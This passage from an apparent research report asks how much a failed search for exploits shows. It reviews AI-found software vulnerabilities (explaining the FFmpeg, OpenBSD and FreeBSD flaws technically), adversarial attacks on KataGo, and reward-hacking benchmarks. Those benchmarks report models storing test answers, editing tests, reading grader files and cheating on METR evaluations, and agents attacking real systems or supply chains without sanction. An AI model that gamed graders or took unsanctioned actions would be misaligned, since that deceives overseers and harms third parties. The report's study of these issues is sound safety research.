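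They then mixed in an equal number of easier maps, each with five paths of five points, and used the standard algorithm again. The model learned to solve the hard maps. When the easy maps had only two paths, or paths of only two points, the model learned shortcuts that failed on the hard maps.

The original model could not solve the hard maps, but the training process had also searched badly, because the same algorithm produced a model that could solve them when given a better mix of problems. Similarly, if a training set includes one grader that is easy to fool, a model might learn to cheat there and then use that skill on a grader it would never have fooled otherwise.

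A nearly flat training curve can also rise suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Standard GRPO, which rewarded only complete solutions, produced no progress. To get the model started, they gave partial credit for each test passed, then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. Its success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, so a run stopped at step 400 would have been recorded as a failure. The rate then climbed abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

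Sun and colleagues' curve was slightly above zero during those 450 steps. A success rate of 0.5 per cent looks flat on a chart but gives training something to reinforce, which a rate of exactly zero does not. Developers can tell the two apart by counting successful rollouts and looking for groups with unequal rewards. When the reward is zero, Verma recommends first checking the variation within groups and the code that extracts the answer. If that code is broken, the grader will fail even correct answers.

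The reward curve is less useful for spotting exploits, because it can rise through honest work, cheating or both. Lyu and colleagues could separate honest work from cheating only because they had a second, hidden check on each answer. The number of exploits does stay flat when a model isn't exploiting the grader, but developers can count only the kinds they know how to recognise.

A planted loophole can show whether a training set-up can find loopholes at all. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer written outside the required format, and the model began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. If a run can't find a loophole that easy, its failure to find a harder one means little.

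Developers who suspect a model is disinclined to exploit a grader can fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of other exploits, then train the copy against that grader. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from one subject often unlocked a model's abilities in others, and EleutherAI's models gained some ability at one unfamiliar type of exploit after fine-tuning on others. If the copy starts exploiting the grader after a few examples, the original model was probably able to do so. If it doesn't, disinclination becomes a less likely explanation, but the exploit may still be too hard for the model or too rare in its rollouts.

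## Exploits found after years of searching

Without a planted loophole, people learn what a failed search missed only if someone later finds an exploit. The way it was found can show what the earlier searches lacked. The same kind of search may have run for longer, a different method may have reached inputs that the old one couldn't, or a more capable searcher may have succeeded with the same method and budget. Often several of these factors change at once.

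### Old flaws in heavily tested software

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the search in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model could read the code, guess at a flaw and run the program to test the guess. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they had the model focus on a different file in each run, starting with the files it had rated most likely to contain flaws.

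One flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to read and write video, was 16 years old. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the line of code containing the flaw five million times without catching it.

In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices from 0 and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Each table entry has 16 bits, so its maximum value is 65,535, which FFmpeg uses to mark blocks not yet assigned to a slice. But the slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg doesn't cap it. If a frame has 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats unassigned blocks as part of it. The program then writes outside its allotted memory and crashes.

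Real videos have only a few slices per frame. A fuzzer that alters videos at random would have to add tens of thousands more to one frame, all valid enough for the decoder to continue. Suppose, generously, that each valid slice has a 99.9 per cent chance of being followed by another in the same frame. The chance of reaching 65,536 is then about 0.999^65,536, or 3 in 10²⁹. Keeping inputs that reach new code, as some fuzzers do, helps little because the decoder runs the same code for the 60,000th slice as for the 600th.

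Five million independent runs without a crash imply, by the rule of three, that the chance of a crash is below 0.6 in a million per run, but only for files like those the fuzzers generated. To expose the flaw, someone reading the code only has to notice that two numbers have different sizes and then build a file with enough slices. Running the same fuzzers for longer would almost certainly not have found it, so changing the method mattered more than adding effort. Carlini and colleagues say that human reviewers had also missed the flaw, so reading the code wasn't always enough.

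The oldest flaw described was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, a standard internet protocol. When data goes missing in transit, the receiving computer can report which ranges of bytes did arrive, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but didn't check the start.

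That omission was usually harmless. A second bug would crash the system if one report both removed the only gap in the list and added a new one. This required the range to start at or before the start of the gap and also beyond everything reported so far, which looks impossible. But OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting them as 32-bit numbers. If an attacker put the start of the range about two billion bytes away from the real data, the subtraction overflowed and both conditions came out true. A reviewer who noticed either bug alone could reasonably have dismissed it.

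Mythos Preview found the flaw in a campaign of about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The runs focused on different files, so the model may have looked closely at the right code in only a few of them, and its success rate on this flaw could be higher than one in 1,000. Repeating the successful run many times would show how reliably the model finds the flaw, and giving an older model the same 1,000 runs would show how much of the success came from the model and how much from the method.

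A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, is a better example of insufficient search. The system's file-sharing server could copy up to 400 bytes from an incoming packet into a 96-byte space. This is a standard programming error, and a careful reader of that function could have spotted it. Carlini and colleagues think people skip important files because "obviously someone would have checked that before". A model can search all the important files.

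The FreeBSD flaw also shows how someone could wrongly conclude that no exploit exists. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged it unexploitable because compilers often add a check that stops this kind of overflow from giving an attacker control. In this function, the compiler had left the check out because the buffer held integers instead of characters. They noticed this only because the model wrote a working exploit, which let anyone on the internet take complete control of the server.

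### From a flaw to a working exploit

Researchers can find a flaw and still fail to build an exploit from it. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI models could build working exploits from flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, a later model, Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the processor in 29 more attempts.

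Both models started from the same known flaws, so a better search for flaws can't explain the difference. Reluctance probably doesn't explain it either, because Opus 4.6 had looked for the flaws itself and wrote two exploits. Mythos Preview was almost certainly better at building exploits. A tester who saw only Opus 4.6's results might have thought these flaws were nearly useless to an attacker.

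The exploits worked against a test program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked the browser's outer defences, including the sandbox that normally confines malicious code. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, several of which may have used the same flaw. It doesn't mean that Mythos Preview found 181 ways to take over a Firefox user's computer.

Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit for a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud companies use to run several customers' systems on one computer and keep them apart. The monitor was written in a language that prevents most memory errors, but the flaw was in an operation exempt from that protection. It let a malicious customer write outside the allotted memory on the host computer. Carlini and colleagues say an attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the host, and might be able to use it as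 one step in a larger attack. A more skilled searcher might produce a working exploit, or the flaw might not allow anything worse than a crash.

### What others have confirmed

The costs, the numbers of runs, the Firefox results, the figure of five million for FFmpeg and the total of several thousand serious vulnerabilities are Anthropic's own claims. When the company published them, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities, and it withheld the details of the rest so that attackers could not use them. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash will let Anthropic prove later that it already had the document, but not that the contents are correct.

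The evidence is better for the flaws Anthropic described in full. The company says maintainers have patched the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, and anyone can inspect those patches because the code is open source. The FreeBSD flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-4747. According to Carlini and colleagues, an independent security company showed that Opus 4.6 could exploit it with human guidance. These facts support the claim that the flaws exist, but not Anthropic's account of how cheaply or independently the model found them.

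Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports of the unpublished flaws before it sent them to maintainers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. The model had already filtered its own findings, and the company sent only the most severe ones for review, so this figure is little help in estimating how many false alarms the model raised in total.

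*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie in Schneier on Security, questions how much of an advance the Mythos model is. It says that Aisle, a security company, replicated many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public. If those models could have found the flaws without help, the flaws survived because nobody had used such models to look for them, and finding them didn't require a more capable one.

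But Aisle's work came after Anthropic had published its examples. Someone who knows which program has a flaw, and roughly what kind, has far less code to search. A smaller model that recognises a flaw when given the right function might never have reached that function when searching a whole operating system. So the replication weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could have found these flaws, but it doesn't show that an older model would have found them with the same budget.

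The Firefox comparison is harder to explain this way, because both models already had the flaws to work from. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) again call the model's skill at exploits a step-change and emphasise its ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks. They also work for Anthropic, so this is not independent confirmation.

### A weakness that self-play left in KataGo

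A case from the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, has stronger independent confirmation. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. Self-play is also a search for exploits, because each copy gains by finding its opponent's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) expected self-play to have found and removed the easy exploits. Many players, including professionals, had also used KataGo since its release in 2019.

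Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. Training it took about 20 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all.

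The researchers blocked that trick with a rule and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture.

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 possible continuations before each move. At that setting, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million continuations, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate with a higher total for KataGo put it at 10 per cent.

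The exploit didn't require great skill at Go. The adversary otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program, without a computer's help. KataGo's developer confirmed the weakness, and others used the attack to beat several more Go programs.

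Lack of effort is also a poor explanation, since KataGo's own training used at least seven times as much computing power as the adversary's. The adversary was trained differently, against a fixed opponent and with rewards only for beating it. In self-play, both sides misjudge the ring in the same way, so neither has much reason to attack it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) likewise suggests that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration.

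#### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on a small share of games that started from positions where the ring attack was already under way. Later versions almost always beat the original adversary. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47 per cent of its games against the May 2023 version when that version searched 4,096 continuations per move.

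Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They attacked newer versions of KataGo that had more than twice as much of the developer's special training. They also ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program that used a vision transformer, in case KataGo's kind of neural network was causing the weakness.

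The table gives their results and those of the original attack. The second column compares the computing power used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the amount used to train its target.

| Target | Adversary's compute | Continuations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10% | 10 million | 72% |
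| KataGo, December 2023 | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, final adversary | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, new adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer's percentage is so high because the program had very little training compared with KataGo. Adapting the original adversary to beat the vision transformer took only about 400 GPU-days, fewer than the 563 used to train the program.

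After nine rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to them. New adversaries still beat it, mostly with variations on the ring attack that looked only slightly different to a human. The adversary that beat the December 2023 version used an unrelated trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing.

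Still, the defences made attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81 per cent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, and its training stopped making progress. The final adversary from the nine rounds, with about five times the computing power, won 59 per cent at the same setting, so a tester who had used only the new adversary's method might have wrongly concluded that KataGo was secure there.

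Go programs are not the only example. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested published defences for AI systems with stronger attacks and reported that the defences failed.

### How long a known exploit stays private

In all these cases, nobody knows how likely the earlier searches were to succeed. Data on exploits that one group keeps secret can help researchers estimate this, because they can measure how long other people take to find the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, covers more than 200 such exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits all used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no publicly released fix.

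On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years between its private discovery and the public disclosure of the underlying flaw. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given collection of these flaws within a year. Once the group found an exploitable flaw, it took a median of only 22 days to develop a fully working exploit.

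For most of that time, the flaw would have looked unexploited to anyone outside the group. The 5.7 per cent leaves out anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, so the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher.

The figures suggest how much a quiet year should reassure someone. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a grader has one exploitable flaw, and that outsiders would find and disclose such a flaw at a constant rate. If there is a 94.3 per cent chance that it stays hidden for a year, the probability of a flaw after a quiet year is

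0.5 × 0.943 ÷ (0.5 × 0.943 + 0.5) = 0.485

So the probability falls only from 50 to about 49 per cent. After ten years without a find, it is 36 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for two average lifetimes, RAND's 6.9 years and a much shorter estimate of one year.

| Assumption | Flaw stays hidden for 1 year | Flaw stays hidden for 10 years | Chance of a flaw after 1 quiet year | Chance of a flaw after 10 quiet years |
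|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% disclosed each year | 94% | 56% | 49% | 36% |
| Average life of 6.9 years | 87% | 23% | 46% | 19% |
| Average life of 1 year | 37% | under 0.01% | 27% | under 0.01% |

If both of RAND's figures described the same constant rate, the first two rows would match, but a rate of 5.7 per cent would give an average life of about 17 years. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the slides from a Black Hat talk on the research, warns that the period chosen can greatly change the rediscovery rate. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives rates of under 1 per cent for the first 90 days and 40 per cent over the whole period of the data. It also notes that the dataset is small and may not be typical.

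An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the average life of an exploit at closer to one year, with a maximum of three, and said the industry had been growing exponentially. If he is right, a few years of finding no exploit in heavily studied software is much better evidence that none exists than it would be under RAND's figures.

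Neither estimate carries over directly to an AI developer's grader. Exploits for popular software are valuable, so many people look for them, but hardly anyone may be looking for exploits in an internal grader. RAND's data, like any such dataset, also includes only flaws that someone found. Harder flaws could stay hidden much longer or never be found.

### Searches that found nothing

Famous discoveries make it look as though programs that go years without a known exploit usually turn out to have one. Suppose researchers re-examine 100 old programs and find exploits in ten. If they publish only those ten, readers won't learn about the 90 in which they found none. Schneier on Security similarly criticizes the Mythos Preview announcement as a "highlight reel".

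A better test fixes a list of targets in advance and reports all the results. Anthropic did this with about 1,000 projects that fuzzers had already been searching through OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service. It ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program).

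Two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each produced between 150 and 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. All three models had one run per entry point, so the difference reflects Mythos Preview's greater capability rather than more attempts. Mythos Preview crashed at least 300 entry points that Opus 4.6 did not.

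More than 90 per cent of the entry points still didn't crash. Some of them probably have no flaw that could cause a crash, while others have one that a single run missed. Anthropic could better estimate how many fall into each group by running the model many more times on a random sample of these entry points. If few of them crashed, it would be more plausible that most of the rest have no such flaw.

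The searches of operating systems also had limits. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't turn any of them into a remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. The model did build nearly a dozen exploits that combined two to four flaws to give someone with an ordinary account full control. In 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, the most serious flaw it found was the one behind the crash, so that campaign didn't find a way for a remote attacker to take control of the system.

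Even known flaws don't always lead to exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 publicly known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. They then asked it to write an exploit for each of the 40, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. The model may have lacked the skill to exploit the others, but some flaws probably can't give an attacker control.

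If a model that often finds similar flaws searches for an exploit and fails, that is much stronger evidence that none exists than an ordinary year in which no exploit is found. Suppose a model finds 80 per cent of the exploitable flaws of a certain kind, and a developer again assumes a 50 per cent chance that a grader has one. If the model finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 17 per cent. At RAND's figure of 5.7 per cent a year, it would take about 27 years without a discovery to lower the probability as much.

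That 80 per cent has to come from tests on similar targets with known flaws. Schneier on Security argues that language models do best on software like the code they trained on, such as popular open-source projects and major browsers, and are likely to do worst on specialised software, such as industrial control systems and medical devices. A model's success with Firefox is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws it would miss in a medical device, and a scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the device has no exploitable flaw than it would be for Firefox.

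## What changes when models become more capable

Carlini and colleagues told Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities, but most models get no such instruction. A developer who switches to a stronger model and still asks only for a date function changes several things at once. The new model may be better at forging the results file, may have less need to forge it, and may have been trained differently on whether to do so.

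In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published experiments with agents that learned from faulty rewards. They varied model size, how finely the agent could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward but did worse by the measure the designers cared about. In some cases, once agents passed a certain level of capability, their behavior changed qualitatively and their true performance fell sharply. Tests on agents below that level would have given no warning of the drop.

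A gradual improvement can have an abrupt effect if an exploit requires many steps to all succeed. Suppose forging the results file takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 50 per cent of the time will succeed in about 0.1 per cent of tries. At 80 per cent per step, it will succeed in about 11 per cent of tries, and at 95 per cent, in about 60 per cent. This is an illustration, and the agents of 2022 may have changed for other reasons.

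Those agents also learned directly from the faulty reward, so little in their training would have discouraged them from exploiting it. Language models start a task with dispositions from earlier training, and a more capable model may be more or less inclined than a weaker one to exploit a flaw.

### Thirteen models with the same shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on four kinds of work: building a data pipeline, searching logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. The models could run commands and had 15 minutes per task. Their instructions were to complete the task, with no mention of evaluation or cheating. Thaman planted no special loopholes but left shortcuts common in test set-ups, such as grader files in a folder the model could read.

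One task asked for the identifiers of certain events in a 50-megabyte log. An honest search took about eight commands. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found an index belonging to the grader that already listed the identifiers and copied them in two commands. Software flagged exploits from the record of commands and files, while a hidden check decided whether the answer was right, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit.

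The table groups the models by developer and orders each group by the share of tasks solved. The harder tasks had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve without them.

| Developer | Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
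| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| OpenAI | o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
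| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The share of tasks a model solves is a poor guide to how often it uses exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share, but o3 used an exploit in 11.8 per cent of standard cases and Opus 4.5 in none. Across all 13 models, the correlation between tasks solved and exploit rate is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from no relation with so few models. The exploit rate mostly rose with success among OpenAI's models, while among Anthropic's it rose and then fell to zero as success kept improving.

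The two DeepSeek models are the most useful pair to compare because they share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's solve rate was only 3.4 percentage points higher, but its exploit rate was 23 times as high. Thaman calls this comparison observational because the later training differed in more than one way. Still, such a small difference in skill seems unlikely to explain the difference in exploit rates.

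Thaman sees the same pattern at the other developers, where models trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reason exploited more than models trained more broadly. This evidence is weaker because Thaman could verify the training only for the DeepSeek pair, and the pattern at Anthropic depends on counting the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more focused on reasoning than Sonnet 4.5.

### What a rate of zero means

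Each model attempted 40 six-step task instances, ten of each kind, and 35 chains, most of which linked several steps so that later ones depended on earlier results. Counting each step and each chain as one observation gives 275, which fits the confidence intervals that Thaman reports. For the two models with no exploits, the upper limit is 1.3 per cent, slightly above the rule of three's 1.1 per cent because Thaman uses a stricter interval. Sonnet 4.5 could therefore exploit as many as 13 of every 1,000 such cases. DeepSeek-V3's interval, 0.1 to 2.6 per cent, overlaps with this range, so these runs don't establish that Sonnet 4.5 exploits less often than V3.

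The limit would be higher if the six steps of an instance were so similar that a model tended to exploit either several of them or none. In that case, treating each of the 40 instances and 35 chains as one independent unit gives a limit of about 4 per cent by the rule of three.

The lowest rates Thaman reports, 0.4 to 0.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 on single kinds of task, can't be simple shares of the runs described. One exploit in ten instances of six steps would already be 1.7 per cent, and even if all 35 chains had been of the same kind, one exploit would be just over 1 per cent. Small differences near the bottom of the range therefore deserve little weight. Thaman also warns against ranking models whose intervals overlap.

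A reported rate of zero means only that the software recognised no exploits. Thaman read 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits, but by the rule of three, up to 6 per cent of unflagged runs could still contain one. That is higher than the reported rates of most low-scoring models. Thaman accepts that new kinds of exploit could go undetected by the software and treats the rates as lower bounds.

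Inability is still a poor explanation for the zeros. Copying from an index takes a couple of commands, and both models solved more than 86 per cent of the tasks. They also used exploits on a few of the harder tasks, which had the same shortcuts. Neither model's increase was statistically significant on its own, but a single genuine exploit shows that a model can carry one out. False alarms are a bigger worry, because three of the 50 flagged runs that Thaman reviewed were borderline cases.

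Thaman didn't ask the models to look for shortcuts, so we can't compare the zero exploit rates with the rates when asked, as we can for EleutherAI's models. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the grader's files in the standard tasks and ignored them, or it may have gone straight to the log and never listed the folder.

### Whether exploits move to harder tasks

Thaman's harder tasks had more data, more decoys and tighter limits. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 commands on them, compared with 12 on the standard tasks, and every model's exploit rate rose. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the altered versions of easier tasks, but in their study a harder task could also make the shortcut harder. Thaman kept the shortcuts the same and changed only the honest route.

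Whether a model exploits a task depends on whether it can check its own work, as well as on effort. In Thaman's chains, exploits became much more common once a chain included a fifth step. A model could check its own results on the first four steps, but the grader judged the fifth against data or limits that the model couldn't see. Thaman attributes the increase to shortcuts becoming more attractive when a model can't confirm that its honest work is good enough.

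This causes a problem for any benchmark that stays the same while models improve. A stronger model can solve more of the tasks honestly, so it has fewer occasions to cheat. A rough version of the effect is

exploit rate = share of tasks the model cannot solve honestly × chance that it exploits those tasks

The figures below are invented.

| Model | Tasks | Cannot solve honestly | Exploits those tasks | Overall exploit rate |
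|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Original | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Stronger | Original | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Stronger | Harder | 50% | 8% | 4% |

On the original tasks, the stronger model looks less than half as likely to cheat as the weaker one, although it is twice as likely to cheat when it gets stuck. Its cheating rate rises to 4 per cent when people start giving it tasks that are as hard for it as the original tasks were for the weaker model. The formula leaves out exploits, such as o3's search of the log, on tasks that the model could have solved without cheating.

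Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) raise this possibility about their own results in *EvilGenie*. They gave models 154 difficult programming problems, with most of the tests and the program that runs them in a folder the models could edit. A model could cheat by storing the expected answers or changing the tests. They compared ten models in a common set-up and found no significant trend in cheating over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for cheating often on ordinary problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less often, but Gabor and colleagues can't rule out that cheating had shifted to harder tasks.

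Their separate tests of commercial coding agents show how much the choice of denominator can matter. On 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, stored answers once, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so three times. But Codex failed to produce an honest, correct solution to only 33 of the problems, against 84 for Claude Code. Exploits therefore made up 3.0 per cent of Codex's failures and 3.6 per cent of Claude Code's. Four exploits are far too few to show either that the agents are equally inclined to cheat or that Codex is more honest.

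The other nine problems had faulty tests. Some accepted only one of several valid answers. In some of these, the accepted answer followed no rule, so a model could hardly pass without storing the answer or altering the tests. Codex stored answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Google's Gemini CLI on two. So GPT-5 could use an exploit that it had used only once in 145 ordinary problems. Its low rate on the ordinary problems came more from having an honest way to pass, or from being unwilling to cheat when one exists, than from lack of skill. A programmer might find it reasonable to store an answer when the test is wrong, so the nine problems are a poor measure of dishonesty.

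Researchers could test whether exploits shift to harder tasks as models improve. For each model, they could choose tasks it solves honestly about half the time, then add the same easy shortcut to every task and compare exploit rates. If the stronger models still exploited less, greater success at honest work would not explain the difference.

### When incomplete work looks like an exploit

Some measures of reward hacking fall simply because stronger models write better programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks. The smallest was a parser for a common data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, and the largest was an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. The measure is

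gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In about 2,000 runs, both weak and strong models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge test, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, but they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. A more typical failure was a database program with separate code for joining tables and for grouping results. It passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the separate parts could not share information. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. It resembles the buggy programs from Qwen 3 4B that EleutherAI's weakest grader failed to catch.

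The smaller gaps therefore mostly show that stronger models are better at honest work. They are weak evidence of whether those models are less willing to cheat, and one of the leading agents produced the most blatant exploit. Codex, this time running GPT-5.2-Codex, had to write a compiler. It stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97 per cent of those tests and none of the hidden ones.

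Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The program managing the run kept whichever version had the higher visible score, which was the table. Codex could make honest progress on the task, but the selection rule favoured the exploit.

Larger programs also worked against the benefit of stronger models. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap exceeded by only the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, so it only loosely predicts the gap on any one project. But if a developer moves to a stronger model and then gives it much larger projects, the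 gap may not shrink.

### Two recent OpenAI models

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had trouble measuring the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol's attempts included obtaining information about hidden tests and extracting source code that revealed the expected answer.

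| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It detected cheating in every attempt on several of the most informative long tasks, so discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for those tasks. This is consistent with exploits clustering where honest work is hardest, but those particular tasks may also have been easy to exploit.

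Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR did not think Sol was significantly more capable than the other leading models, so the higher rate didn't require a large advantage in capability. METR based that judgement partly on scores OpenAI had shared, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can change the cheating rate. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

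GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with suitable tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulations and found that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on.

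That alone doesn't show that Astra is more willing to attack. It may have tried more often, or its greater cyber skill may have got it further when it tried. Comparing attempts with completed attacks would help tell these apart.

OpenAI reports the opposite trend in its own alignment tests, where Astra was less likely than Sol overall to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a summary of the tests by the security company Socket, reports that Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73 in one simulation of 54,218 tasks. Astra still received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

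Both results can be true, because a broad sample of tasks includes many with no tempting opportunity, while AISI built a setting to study one kind of attack. A model can behave better on average and worse in a particular situation, so a low overall rate does not reliably predict what it will do there.

An accident at AISI also suggests that models differ a good deal. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in ten of 122 runs across several models. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from Sol, running without the classifiers that normally guard against cyber misuse. These counts depend on how many runs each model had, so they aren't rates.

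### Which explanations capability weakens

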